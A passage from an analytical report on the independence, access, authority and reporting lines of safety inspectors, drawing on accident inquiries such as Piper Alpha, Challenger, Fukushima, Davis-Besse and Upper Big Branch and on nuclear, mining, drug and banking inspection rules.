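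Advance notice can make a plant safer if it prompts the plant to repair a machine and keep it in good order afterwards, even though the inspector records no violations. The repair improves safety much less if the foreman removes a replaced guard once the inspector leaves. To tell these cases apart, an inspectorate would need to follow some announced visits with unannounced ones, as the back-checkers did in Gujarat.

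An inspector who arrives unannounced may also see fewer violations than she would have by appointment, because the process is idle or the relevant engineer is away. At sites where she needs an escort, a landing place or someone to operate the equipment, one compromise is to announce a period of several weeks but not the day, or to announce the visit but not which machines and records she will check.

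## What accident investigations found about inspectors

After a major accident, investigators can study one site in depth by questioning the people involved, reading their records and tracing how a fault went uncorrected. A researcher with a database of inspections usually cannot do this. In the cases below, the inspectors' separation from operations ranged from weak to complete.

| Case | Inspectors | Whom they answered to |
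|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha oil platform, 1988 | Department of Energy inspectors | The ministry also responsible for oil production |
| Space shuttles Challenger (1986) and Columbia (2003) | NASA's safety staff | NASA, whose programmes also paid for much of their work |
| Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, 2011 | Japan's nuclear safety agency | The ministry that promoted nuclear power |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2024 | Boeing employees acting for the regulator, and the regulator's own inspectors | Boeing and the regulator respectively |
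| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, 2002 | Federal inspectors stationed at the plant | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Upper Big Branch coal mine, 2010 | Federal mine inspectors | The US Department of Labor |

### Inspectors in the ministry that promoted the industry

On 6 July 1988, workers on Occidental Petroleum's Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea tried to restart a pump without knowing that another crew had removed one of its safety valves. Condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas, leaked and exploded, and 167 men died. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, found that the leak happened because the earlier shift had not passed on the information about the valve and because the permit-to-work system, which should stop one job from endangering another, had broken down (Vielvoye, 1990, *Oil & Gas Journal*).

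Department of Energy inspectors had visited the platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. Cullen called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety". Even allowing for the inspectors only taking samples, he found that they had missed clear deficiencies that were easy to find. The inquiry uncovered several long-standing problems. For example, scale had blocked many of the nozzles meant to spray water on a fire, and the crew kept the diesel fire pumps on manual control during diving despite a recommendation to end this practice.

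The department was responsible for both oil production and offshore safety. Hansard's *Piper Alpha Platform* records that an MP raised this conflict in Parliament the day after the disaster. But the conflict seems to have played little part in Cullen's reasoning. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told MPs that Cullen had found no evidence that the department put production before safety (Hansard, 1990). Wakeham added that Cullen had not based his main recommendation, to move the inspectors to another body, on the question of independence.

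Wakeham ran the department that Cullen had criticised, so he had a reason to stress this. Still, Cullen's explanations for the poor inspections mostly concern what the inspectors could see. He blamed persistent understaffing and inadequate guidance, and he doubted that this type of inspection could ever assess how well a company managed safety. Frank Dobson, for the opposition, said that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations at the time of the disaster. Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. The two men were probably counting different kinds of inspector at different dates.

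The department had already detected one of the faults that led to the explosion, but this did not prevent the disaster. The permit system had broken down before, in a 1987 accident that killed a worker. The department investigated, and Occidental was convicted and fined, but according to Dobson the company still did not change the system.

Several bodies inspected Piper Alpha. A minister explained in Hansard's *Piper Alpha* that the Department of Transport examined the fire-fighting equipment every two years, while a separate certifying authority checked the structure's fire protection. In Laffont and Martimort's model, dividing supervision in this way can make side deals harder. Cullen was more concerned about superficial inspections than about side deals, and he recommended a single body. On balance, he thought it should be part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which already regulated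 large industrial plants on land. In 1980 the majority of an earlier committee had decided, also on balance, that the Department of Energy should keep the job.

The government moved the inspectors in April 1991. According to Hansard (1991), the staff of the department's offshore safety division formed the core of HSE's new one. Many of the same people now did the same job for a different ministry, which could have made the move an unusually good test of structural independence if other things had not changed at the same time. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, reported that the new division, which he led, had grown in its first year from about 100 staff to 226, including 108 inspectors. The government also planned to raise the division's budget from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95. New rules would require every operator to submit for HSE's acceptance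 a "safety case", a document showing that it had identified the main hazards and could control them. If inspections later improved, any of these changes could have been the reason.

Investigators of the Fukushima accident put much more of the blame on the regulator's lack of independence. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) belonged to Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity needed to cool the reactors at the Tokyo Electric Power Company's (TEPCO) Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three of them melted down.

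The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission, appointed by Japan's parliament, concluded in 2012 that the regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions to do so.

The commission described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*. beSpacific's *Report* quotes the commission as attributing the accident to collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission traced the root causes to the organisations and the regulatory system rather than to the competence of individuals. This explanation is broader than the side deals in Tirole's model.

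The rules themselves were also weak, so NISA's position does not explain everything. The commission found that another regulatory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told operators they did not need to consider a prolonged loss of all power, and had then asked them to write the justification for this. Inspectors who only check compliance cannot cite a plant for lacking equipment that the rules do not require, whoever they report to.

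In 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is outside the ministry. But a new reporting line does not necessarily change how a regulator inspects. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2026), a separate inquiry, contrasts two kinds of regulation. In the "homework" kind, the regulator sets tasks and treats an operator that completes them as safe. In the "objective-driven" kind, the regulator sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator must work out how to meet it. A fully independent regulator that sets homework could still miss dangers its tasks do not cover.

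### Safety staff inside the organisation

The space shuttle Challenger broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had seen damaged O-rings after earlier flights. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that two NASA centres had placed their safety offices under the managers whose work those offices were supposed to check.

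The sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why none of NASA's safety bodies had identified the flaws in the joint's design. In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), she attributes the failure to the autonomy and interdependence of regulators and the organisations they regulate. An autonomous regulator is a separate organisation, so it has to get much of its information from the people it oversees, who understand the work better and know which documents matter. The two organisations are interdependent because each needs something from the other, such as money, information or political support. A regulator may therefore hesitate to impose a penalty that would also harm itself.

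Vaughan's two features make the problem hard to solve just by moving inspectors into or out of the organisation. NASA's internal safety staff were close to the work but depended on NASA for their resources. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, was further removed but relied on NASA for information. This is much like the trade-off between knowledge and honesty in the economic models, but Vaughan's account doesn't require a corrupt bargain.

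Vaughan first thought that managers had broken safety rules to keep to the launch schedule. Her later research showed that some of the apparent violations were waivers that NASA's rules allowed, and *Theorizing disaster* recounts how her own mistakes led her to errors in the official record of the accident. Engineers had examined the O-ring damage after each flight, judged it acceptable and followed the procedure for recording that decision, so an inspector looking for broken rules might have found the paperwork in order. Each safe return made the next decision to fly seem more reasonable, a process Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance.

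Seventeen years after Challenger, a piece of insulating foam broke off during Columbia's launch and damaged its wing. The shuttle disintegrated as it returned to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven more astronauts. Foam had also come off on earlier flights. Vaughan recalls that a few days after the accident, the shuttle programme's manager, Ron Dittemore, held up a large piece of foam and said NASA had been "comfortable with it". She points out that someone in his position could have said the same about O-ring damage before Challenger.

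*The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's 2003 report, found that safety staff had failed to assess anomalies adequately and had often accepted critical risks without quantitative or qualitative support, even when they had the tools for a fuller assessment. NASA had told the board that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. The board concluded that this did not reflect reality, so the safety staff had authority on paper that they did not use.

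The same chapter describes how an earlier reform failed. After Challenger, NASA set up an independent safety office at its headquarters, as the presidential commission had recommended. But the head of the office had no direct authority over safety work across the agency, and safety staff still depended on the centres and programmes for their funding, a dependence that had worried the commission. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger had never been fixed.

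The board wanted to take two jobs away from the shuttle programme. An independent technical authority would control the shuttle's specifications and approve any waivers, and an independent safety organisation would directly command safety oversight at every level. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," the board member Stephen Turcotte said, according to Warwick. Under the technical authority, programme managers could no longer waive a requirement themselves and still count as complying. This addresses the problem that Vaughan found with the waivers, but it would work only if the authority's engineers had not also become used to foam falling off.

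Under an arrangement called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises a unit of Boeing employees to inspect aircraft and issue airworthiness certificates on its behalf. The FAA gets inspectors who know the aircraft well, but Boeing pays them.

The rules are meant to protect these employees from managers responsible for production. In a penalty case announced in 2020, the FAA alleged that employees in two ODA units had reported to managers who were not in approved ODA positions between November 2017 and July 2019. It also alleged that other Boeing managers had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. Boeing later reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that the new structure left fewer opportunities for interference, but that managers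 could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

Minutes after take-off on 5 January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of a new Boeing 737 MAX 9. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned quality control, with hundreds at factories belonging to Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. The FAA also said that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule. According to Michigan Public (2025), the unit member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing had 30 days to respond and said it was reviewing the proposal.

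This incident resembles the example of the safety officer and the punch press. The FAA learned of this attempt, but it may not learn of those that succeed. The incident is good evidence that such pressure exists, but it cannot show how often the pressure works.

The FAA's own inspectors, who were independent of Boeing, were also criticized. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, spent 17 months examining the door panel. Mexico Business News' *Boeing Faces US$3 Million FAA Fine for Safety Issues* quotes its conclusion that ineffective FAA inspections and audits had contributed to the accident, along with deficiencies in Boeing's manufacturing and safety oversight. Aviación al Día's *FAA Proposes $3.1 Million Fine Against Boeing for Safety Violations* (2025) reports that a government oversight body had also warned that the FAA had no effective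 system for monitoring production plants and had not resolved complaints of undue pressure on ODA staff.

After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the factories, and a 2024 audit found 97 instances of non-compliance. The FAA also did its own checks of every 737 MAX and 787 before delivery. In late September 2025 it began to return some of this work to Boeing, and the two now issue certificates in alternate weeks. If the aircraft finished in odd and even weeks are similar, comparing the faults recorded in each could usefully measure the effect of changing the inspector.

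### Separate inspectors who missed the fault

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stationed its own "resident inspectors" at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. They worked on site every day and were structurally independent of the plant's operator, FirstEnergy. In March 2002, FirstEnergy discovered a hole in the reactor's steel lid. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the hole was about 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep. It went through the carbon steel to a thin stainless-steel liner, the last barrier holding back the reactor's high-pressure cooling water.

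Cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the reactor. Water had leaked through cracks in the nozzles on the lid and evaporated, leaving acid that ate away the steel. An NRC team found that there had been evidence of corrosion since at least 1998 and that FirstEnergy had missed several chances to identify it. The company had also broken an NRC requirement by not properly removing the boric acid deposits from the lid.

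The inspectors had seen some of this evidence. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector was shown a photograph, reproduced in GAO (2004), of rust and boric acid on the lid. GAO found that the resident inspectors also knew about air filters clogged with boric acid. They did not realise that these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully describe them to other NRC staff, some of whom might have recognised the problem.

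The inspectors saw the rust but did not recognize the violation, and they left things out of their reports though they had no apparent reason to protect the company. The case therefore does not fit neatly into either half of the detection identity. Separating the inspectors further from FirstEnergy would not have helped, but training them in what boric acid does to steel might have.

The NRC's own assumptions probably made the warning signs easier to dismiss. In 1993, the industry concluded that leaking nozzles were unlikely to badly damage a reactor lid because someone would detect the leaks first, and the NRC agreed, according to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC brochure. An inspector who accepted this reasoning would have had less reason to worry about boric acid on the lid, although the reasoning relied on people taking such signs seriously.

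The NRC also had authority that it did not use. In 2001, its staff prepared an order to shut the plant down to inspect the nozzles, but the agency dropped it and let the plant run until February 2002. *Davis-Besse* (2003), a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticised this decision. According to *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, an NRC task force concluded that the incident was preventable and blamed the NRC, the industry and the owner for failing to follow up on experience at other plants. It also found that the owner had not given safety enough attention and that the NRC had failed to combine information it already had.

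The operator of the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia deceived inspectors. An explosion there killed 29 miners on 5 April 2010. A small methane ignition set off coal dust that Massey Energy, the mine's owner, had illegally allowed to build up. Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), part of the US Department of Labor, had visited the mine repeatedly.

Massey warned its staff when inspectors arrived at the mine, which gave foremen time to correct or hide violations while the inspectors traveled underground. The mine's chief of security had directed staff to give these warnings, and a federal court convicted him of lying to MSHA about the practice. At a U.S. Senate hearing, a senator recalled a miner's testimony that Massey mines followed safety laws only when inspectors were present. Massey also intimidated miners so that they would not report hazards.

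The company also kept two sets of records: an examination book, which the law required and which inspectors and miners could read, and a production book for its own use. Safety+Health's *MSHA* reports that Kevin Stricklin, an MSHA official, cited three dates on which the production book mentioned safety problems that did not appear in the examination book. The company could legally keep a second book, but it still had to record hazards in the examination book.

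The production book suggests that Massey's employees noticed hazards that the inspectors did not know about. The employees recorded some of these hazards where their managers could see them but the government could not. An inspector could have learned about some of them by reading the production book.

Deception explains only part of what the inspectors missed. MSHA's internal reviewers found that in the 18 months before the explosion, inspectors failed to examine parts of the mine and overlooked coal dust accumulations and flaws in the ventilation plan. Safety+Health's *MSHA review describes enforcement mistakes at UBB* reports that the reviewers blamed budget cuts, inexperienced inspectors and management turnover, among other things. Inspectors also checked the company's records of coal dust cleanup inconsistently, according to Government Executive's *Mine safety agency admits to faulty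 inspections* (2012).

MSHA's internal reviewers also had a conflict of interest, since they were judging their own agency. They interviewed 90 current and former employees and read more than 12,500 documents. They acknowledged many mistakes but said that no evidence linked MSHA employees' actions to the disaster. The Secretary of Labor asked an outside group, the Independent Assessment Panel, to assess their work. In *An Independent Panel Assessment of An Internal Review of MSHA Enforcement Actions* (2012), the panel used much of the same evidence but concluded that timely enforcement would have reduced the chance of the explosion and might have prevented it. The two groups disagreed mainly about responsibility, and the internal reviewers were more lenient towards MSHA.

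### Whether the reforms improved detection

Governments and companies made many changes after these accidents, but the figures they published mostly describe staff, money and recommendations, not how well inspectors detected violations. Barrell could report how many offshore inspectors HSE had hired, but not what share of violations they found. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. MSHA published a corrective action plan in 2012.

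Later inspections in the North Sea provide only indirect evidence. Woolfson, a critic of the new offshore regime, described a government inspection that found serious maintenance failings on Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. Some sources told him that 11 important safety valves had not worked properly when the platform shut down. The findings could mean that inspectors had become better at finding faults, that the operator was still careless, or both. HSE also published an evaluation of the safety-case rules in 1995, but those rules were only one of the changes that accompanied the inspectors' move. According to HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025), the regulator warned the industry in 2018 that its safety performance was stagnating. That performance depends on the whole system, and inspection is only one part of it.

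To measure how a reform affected detection, a regulator would have needed to re-check inspections at a random sample of mines or platforms both before and after the reform. This is difficult after an accident, because a government under pressure to act is unlikely to spend a year measuring the old system before replacing it.

NASA changed its safety organisation after the Challenger accident, but investigators found many of the same weaknesses after the Columbia accident. This is the closest thing to a before-and-after test, and the result is discouraging. However, the reform had left safety staff dependent on the programmes for money, so its failure is little evidence of what full independence would have achieved.

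### Why accidents alone can mislead

Accident investigators study failures, and they rarely write long reports about plants where the inspector found a fault, the company fixed it and no accident followed. Their reports can therefore make good and bad inspectors look the same.

Suppose a country has 1,000 plants, each with one fault that could cause a disaster. Its inspectors find 900 of these faults and have them repaired. If 10 of the remaining 100 plants blow up, investigators will discover that the inspectors missed the fault at all 10, although they found 90% of the faults overall. Suppose inspectors in a second country with 1,000 such plants find only half the faults. If the same proportion of missed faults lead to a disaster, 50 plants blow up. The individual accident reports from the two countries could be much alike. A researcher could tell which country's inspectors were better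 only by comparing the number of accidents with the number of plants.

The same problem affects comparisons between kinds of inspector. The NRC stations inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States, so any near miss at one will happen under their supervision. Davis-Besse shows that resident inspectors can miss a serious fault, but there was no similar American plant without them to compare it with. Researchers also can't conclude from Fukushima that regulators usually fail when they are part of a ministry that promotes nuclear power, unless they also study ministries of that kind whose plants had no accident.

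Hindsight can also make warning signs seem clearer than they were at the time. A photograph of rust on a reactor lid looks alarming to anyone who knows about the hole underneath, but the inspector in 2000 had many other things to look at, most of them presumably harmless. Vaughan's research on Challenger is valuable partly because she reconstructed what engineers knew before each launch, as well as what their warnings meant afterwards.

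Who investigates also matters, as the two reviews of MSHA show. One of the five members of the NRC's first team at Davis-Besse was a resident inspector at the plant, according to NRC (2002). He probably gave the team useful knowledge of the site, but he was also investigating a fault at a plant that his own office was responsible for inspecting. In Japan, four separate commissions investigated Fukushima. *Lessons From Fukushima*, a comparison of their reports, describes enormous mistrust among the bodies that set them up, each of which expected the others' results to be biased. This mistrust affected whom they appointed and what methods they used.

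Accident reports are much better evidence of how a finding can get lost than of how often that happens. They can reveal causes that a count of violations would miss, such as an inspector who did not understand a photograph or a company that recorded its hazards in a second book. The Columbia board also compared NASA with organisations that had managed dangerous technology for years with few accidents, including the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme. This gave the board some idea of what successful safety organisations had in common, but it had chosen them because they had succeeded and was studying NASA because it had failed.

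## Access, authority and reporting in standing inspection programmes

Massey's staff broke a 1977 federal law when they warned crews at Upper Big Branch that inspectors had arrived. Congress had passed the law because mines were already getting such warnings. Legislatures and regulators wrote many of the other rules for permanent inspection programmes for similar reasons, after someone had found a way to defeat the inspectors. Few programmes are strong on access, authority and reporting line at once.

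### Access to the site

Before 1977, people in the coalfields often called a mine to warn that inspectors were coming, which gave the operator time to change conditions. In *What qualifies as 'advance notice' under the Mine Act?*, Doran and Lopez (2022) give this as the reason for section 103(a) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act, under which "no advance notice of an inspection shall be provided to any person". The same section requires inspectors to cover all of every underground mine at least four times a year (OpenJurist, *Inspections, investigations, and recordkeeping*). A mine manager can therefore expect a visit every few months but should not know the day.

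The ban on warning crews about an inspection is difficult to apply underground. People at the surface see the inspector arrive and may have to find her a ride, while the crew she wants to observe may be miles away. In a brief against the coal company KenAmerican, the U.S. Department of Labor (2021) argued that the law forbids even implied or coded warnings, whatever the operator intended, and that the need to arrange rides and escorts is no excuse.

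Giving advance notice of an inspection is a crime, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Unauthorized Advance Notice Of Inspection*. But a warning takes only a few words over a mine phone, and MSHA can punish it only if it finds out. Two years after the Upper Big Branch explosion, the U.S. Department of Labor's *Advance notification of federal mine inspectors still a serious problem* reported that some operators were still tipping off their employees, although MSHA had recently caught several. International Coal News quotes Joseph Main, then the head of MSHA, as saying such people "know how to fix problems when the MSHA inspector is on site". If he was right, these crews already knew about the violations, and a surprise visit was mainly useful for seeing how they worked on an ordinary day.

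A resident inspector works at the nuclear plant she inspects, so staff expect to see her on site, but she can still make a surprise visit to the control room if nobody calls ahead. Section 50.70 of the NRC's regulations, published in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspections* (2014), requires a reactor's operator to ensure that its employees and contractors do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence to others at the site unless she asks them to. A copy on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, had the same wording in February 2026.

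The operator must also give an NRC inspector "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", once she has shown identification and complied with the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. This wording is meant to stop operators from delaying an inspector while staff tidy up, but the comparison with employees also limits the access she can demand. NRC guidance emphasises the word "equivalent" and discusses plants that train new employees or escort them while they learn the site. An operator can presumably require the same of a new inspector.

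An inspector who needs an escort can also lose the element of surprise. In a reply quoted in that guidance, someone who was apparently a plant operator called the wait for an escort a minor delay and offered to have one ready if the inspector announced her visit in advance. Accepting would get her in faster, but the plant would know she was coming. A resident inspector who has finished her training and can walk around alone doesn't face this choice, which is a practical advantage of stationing her at the site.

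When the NRC proposed these rules, some operators also wanted to restrict inspectors' access to commercially sensitive information. The NRC replied that the law requires federal employees to keep such information confidential, and that it reviews every inspection report for proprietary information before publishing it. One commenter argued that unannounced access was an unconstitutional search, citing a 1978 Supreme Court ruling that OSHA inspectors need a warrant if an employer refuses them entry. The NRC answered that its licensees had agreed to inspections in advance. An employer that has made no such agreement can turn an OSHA inspector away until she gets a warrant, which gives the employer time to fix a violation, such as a missing machine guard, before she sees it.

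The same rule requires the operator to give the resident inspector a rent-free, heated office with "both visual and acoustic privacy". The suggested size for a plant with one reactor is 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies the furniture and telephones. Privacy matters because an employee may not want his foreman to see or hear him talking to an inspector. At Upper Big Branch, where Massey intimidated miners who might have reported hazards, inspectors needed private conversations with miners more than another walk through the mine.

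### Authority to stop work

Inspectors with good access may still lack the authority to stop dangerous work. A resident inspector at a nuclear plant cannot order it to shut down. Under the NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, the inspection manual chapter on supervising inspectors, her managers oversee decisions on how serious a finding is and whether to take enforcement action. The agency can order a shutdown, but it prepared an order for Davis-Besse and then dropped it.

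Federal mine inspectors have much more power to stop dangerous work than OSHA inspectors do. If a mine inspector finds an imminent danger, section 107 of the Mine Act requires her to order everyone out of the affected area except the people needed to fix the problem. She does not need the mine manager's consent or a court's permission, and the area stays closed until an inspector finds that the danger has gone. She can also withdraw miners if the operator has not corrected an earlier violation in the time allowed. The operator can challenge a withdrawal order before an independent commission. An OSHA inspector who finds an equally dangerous press can only ask the employer to stop using it, and if the employer refuses, OSHA has to go to court.

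The Mine Act also reduces the pay that miners lose in a closure. Miners sent out by a withdrawal order keep their regular pay for the rest of the shift, and those on the next shift get up to four hours' pay if the order is still in force. An inspector who knows this has less reason to feel she is taking money from the people she is trying to protect. By contrast, staff on the oil platforms in the Gulf of Mexico complained to inspectors about losing their bonuses.

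Under the Mine Act, MSHA can notify a mine that it has shown a pattern of serious violations. After that, each new serious violation leads to a withdrawal order until an inspection of the whole mine finds none. The Labor Department's inspector general reported in 2010 that MSHA had not successfully used this power in 32 years. A power that operators have never seen used probably does little to deter them.

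Inspectors employed by the operator usually have less formal power. The NRC requires every nuclear operator to run a quality assurance programme, whose staff check that people have done safety-related work correctly. Criterion I of Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations gives these staff "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that someone has carried them out. They must be sufficiently independent of cost and schedule when these conflict with safety. The person responsible for quality at a site must also have direct access to whatever level of management the job requires, according to the copy on CustomsMobile. This should prevent a supervisor with a deadline from withholding an unfavourable report.

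The criterion lets the operator decide what counts as "sufficient" authority and organisational freedom. The same phrase appears in the Code of Federal Regulations for the storage of used nuclear fuel. The criterion does not explicitly give quality staff the power to stop work, but an operator can add this to its own programme. The programme for Fermi 3, a planned reactor in Michigan, has a section on this power. Leaving these decisions to operators makes the rule easy to apply to very different organisations, but it also makes violations hard to prove. An inspector would find it much harder to establish that a quality engineer had too little freedom than that nobody signed a form.

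The Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit* requires each drug manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, containers, labels, materials in production and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under the Code's *Production record review*, it must review and approve all production and control records, which gives it a chance to notice a skipped step even if the finished tablets pass their tests.

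The drug rule also changes what happens when an inspector does nothing. A mine keeps running unless an inspector intervenes, so an inspector who has agreed to conceal a violation only has to leave it out of her report. A batch of drugs stays in the warehouse until the quality unit approves it, so to conceal a violation for a production manager, someone in the unit has to knowingly sign a false approval, which creates evidence against the signer. This probably makes concealment less attractive, but it also gives managers a reason to press for a signature, as Boeing employees allegedly did to get a 737 MAX delivered on time.

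The text of that rule does not specify who appoints the head of the quality unit, sets her pay or can dismiss her. A company could therefore give her complete authority over each batch and still have her report to the plant manager whose output she can block.

### Who receives the findings

In the 1970s, the FDA discovered that some laboratories testing the safety of new drugs on animals had submitted careless or fraudulent studies. In 1978 it issued rules requiring each laboratory to have a quality assurance unit. The unit must be "entirely separate from and independent of" the people who direct and conduct the study it monitors, according to the text published by FindLaw. The Environmental Protection Agency applies the same wording to tests of chemicals, in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Quality assurance unit*.

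The words "for any given study" appear to allow a scientist to run one study and inspect a colleague's, so a small laboratory may not need a full-time inspector. But two scientists who inspect each other's work can go easy on each other.

The unit must immediately tell both the study director and the laboratory's management about any problem likely to affect the integrity of a study. The study director needs to know so that he can fix the problem, but he also has the most to lose if others find out. Because management is told at the same time, he can't hide it. The unit must also check that the final report matches the raw data, and attach a signed statement giving the dates on which it inspected the study and reported to management.

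The laboratory must show FDA inspectors the unit's procedures and records of when each inspection took place, which part of the study it covered and who did it. It does not have to show them the unit's findings, and the FDA's general policy has been not to ask for them, because it believes people will write more candidly if they are not also writing for the regulator. This should increase the share of problems that the unit reports to management, but the FDA then has to rely on management to act.

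The US Navy's reactor programme is more centralised. Its representatives at shipyards and other sites report to the programme's headquarters instead of to the yard or the ship. A yard manager who is behind schedule therefore cannot overrule a representative or affect her promotion. The director normally serves for eight years, long enough to outlast many of the officers and officials who might want a different decision.

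The director is also responsible for designing, building and maintaining the reactors. The representatives are structurally independent of the yard, but headquarters has a stake in the work they inspect. This dual role may help the representatives technically, because headquarters knows the reactors better than almost anyone else. But a representative who thinks headquarters has approved a bad design has to report it to the people who approved it. The Columbia board admired the programme, but nobody can tell from the Navy's good record how much is due to the reporting line and how much to training or money.

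Companies in many industries use the *Three Lines Model*, which the Institute of Internal Auditors published in 2020, to describe similar choices. The first line provides the company's products and services and manages the risks of doing so. The second line, which usually includes the safety department, helps the first line manage risk and challenges its decisions. Both lines are part of management. The third line is internal audit, which is accountable to the board.

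In the punch-press plant, the operator and foreman are in the first line and the safety officer is in the second. An internal auditor could check whether the safety officer records the missing machine guards she sees, and could tell the board if the chief executive had discouraged her from recording them.

The institute's *Global Internal Audit Standards*, which took effect in January 2025, require the board to authorise the appointment and removal of the chief auditor. They also bar auditors from assessing any activity they were responsible for in the previous 12 months. These rules protect the auditor from the managers she audits, but she normally has no power to stop work. The rules also assume that the board wants to know about problems, just as the economic models assume that the owner does.

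The reporting line inside a regulator can matter too. In February 2026, the NRC announced that it would combine its licensing and inspection teams, according to POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026). A single business line will cover both for operating reactors. The NRC expects this to improve coordination and create "a single point of accountability". But an executive order also sets deadlines for licensing decisions, of 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for licence renewals. Although the inspectors remain independent of the plants, a manager who has to meet those deadlines may be less receptive to an inspector who reports a problem.

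### Resident examiners in large banks

American bank regulators also station teams of examiners inside the largest banks. Banks do not appoint or pay these examiners individually, but must give them wide access to records. After the 2008 financial crisis, William Dudley, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much.

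Beim interviewed New York Fed staff for his 2009 report, which described supervisors who deferred too readily to the banks. The examiners who worked most closely with a bank depended on it for information, and some avoided confrontation to keep the information coming. One person told Beim that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, and a search for consensus could weaken a finding before it reached the bank.

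Vaughan found the same interdependence between NASA and its safety bodies. A bank can't dismiss an examiner, but it can answer her questions slowly or send a less helpful employee to deal with her. A resident examiner needs good relations with the same people every day, so she may feel this pressure more than one who visits twice a year. Beim relied mainly on what staff told him and did not measure how many violations they had missed. Still, the staff had little to gain by describing their own institution as too deferential.

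The New York Fed faced a similar accusation a few years later. In 2012 it fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, after seven months. She alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change her conclusion that the bank had no adequate policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied firing her for that reason, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. If her account is accurate, the pressure came through the regulator's own managers, and more independence from Goldman would not have protected her.

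Examiners may also hope to work for a bank one day. A federal law therefore requires senior examiners to wait a year after leaving the regulator before taking a job with a bank they had recently been responsible for examining. This makes it harder for a bank to reward leniency with an immediate job offer, but it doesn't address the everyday dependence that Beim described.

The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had recorded many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough, so detecting them was of little use.

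### Tour limits and other protections

Nuclear resident inspectors risk the same deference, and the NRC has several rules to prevent it. Its manual chapter on objectivity defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" towards the company and its employees, so an inspector who exaggerates minor faults would also fail the standard.

The best-known protection is the tour limit. The NRC (2013) set a maximum of seven years at one site for all resident inspectors, and the NRC (2019) applied the same limit to residents at nuclear fuel facilities, with short extensions for those who would otherwise have to move in winter or early spring. The March 2025 revision of the 2013 chapter omits the seven-year limit. It does not restrict an inspector's total time in the position if her performance is acceptable, but the 2013 version included the same provision alongside the limit. The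 limit may still apply through other documents. NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) asks each regional office how many inspectors have exceptions to a seven-year maximum and a four-year minimum.

The seven-year maximum should stop an inspector from becoming too close to the plant, while the minimum stops her from leaving soon after she has learned how it works. But seven years is long compared with how quickly familiarity seems to matter in other industries. At medical-device plants, recalls were already more common after the same investigator's second visit, whereas a nuclear resident may walk past the same pump several hundred times in her first two years.

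A shorter maximum stay would cost more. Suppose an agency keeps two inspectors at each of 50 sites. It has to replace about 14 of them a year if they all stay for seven years, but 25 if they all leave after four. Each replacement needs training and perhaps help with moving house. The agency would also have more inspectors in their first year at a site, when they know the least about it.

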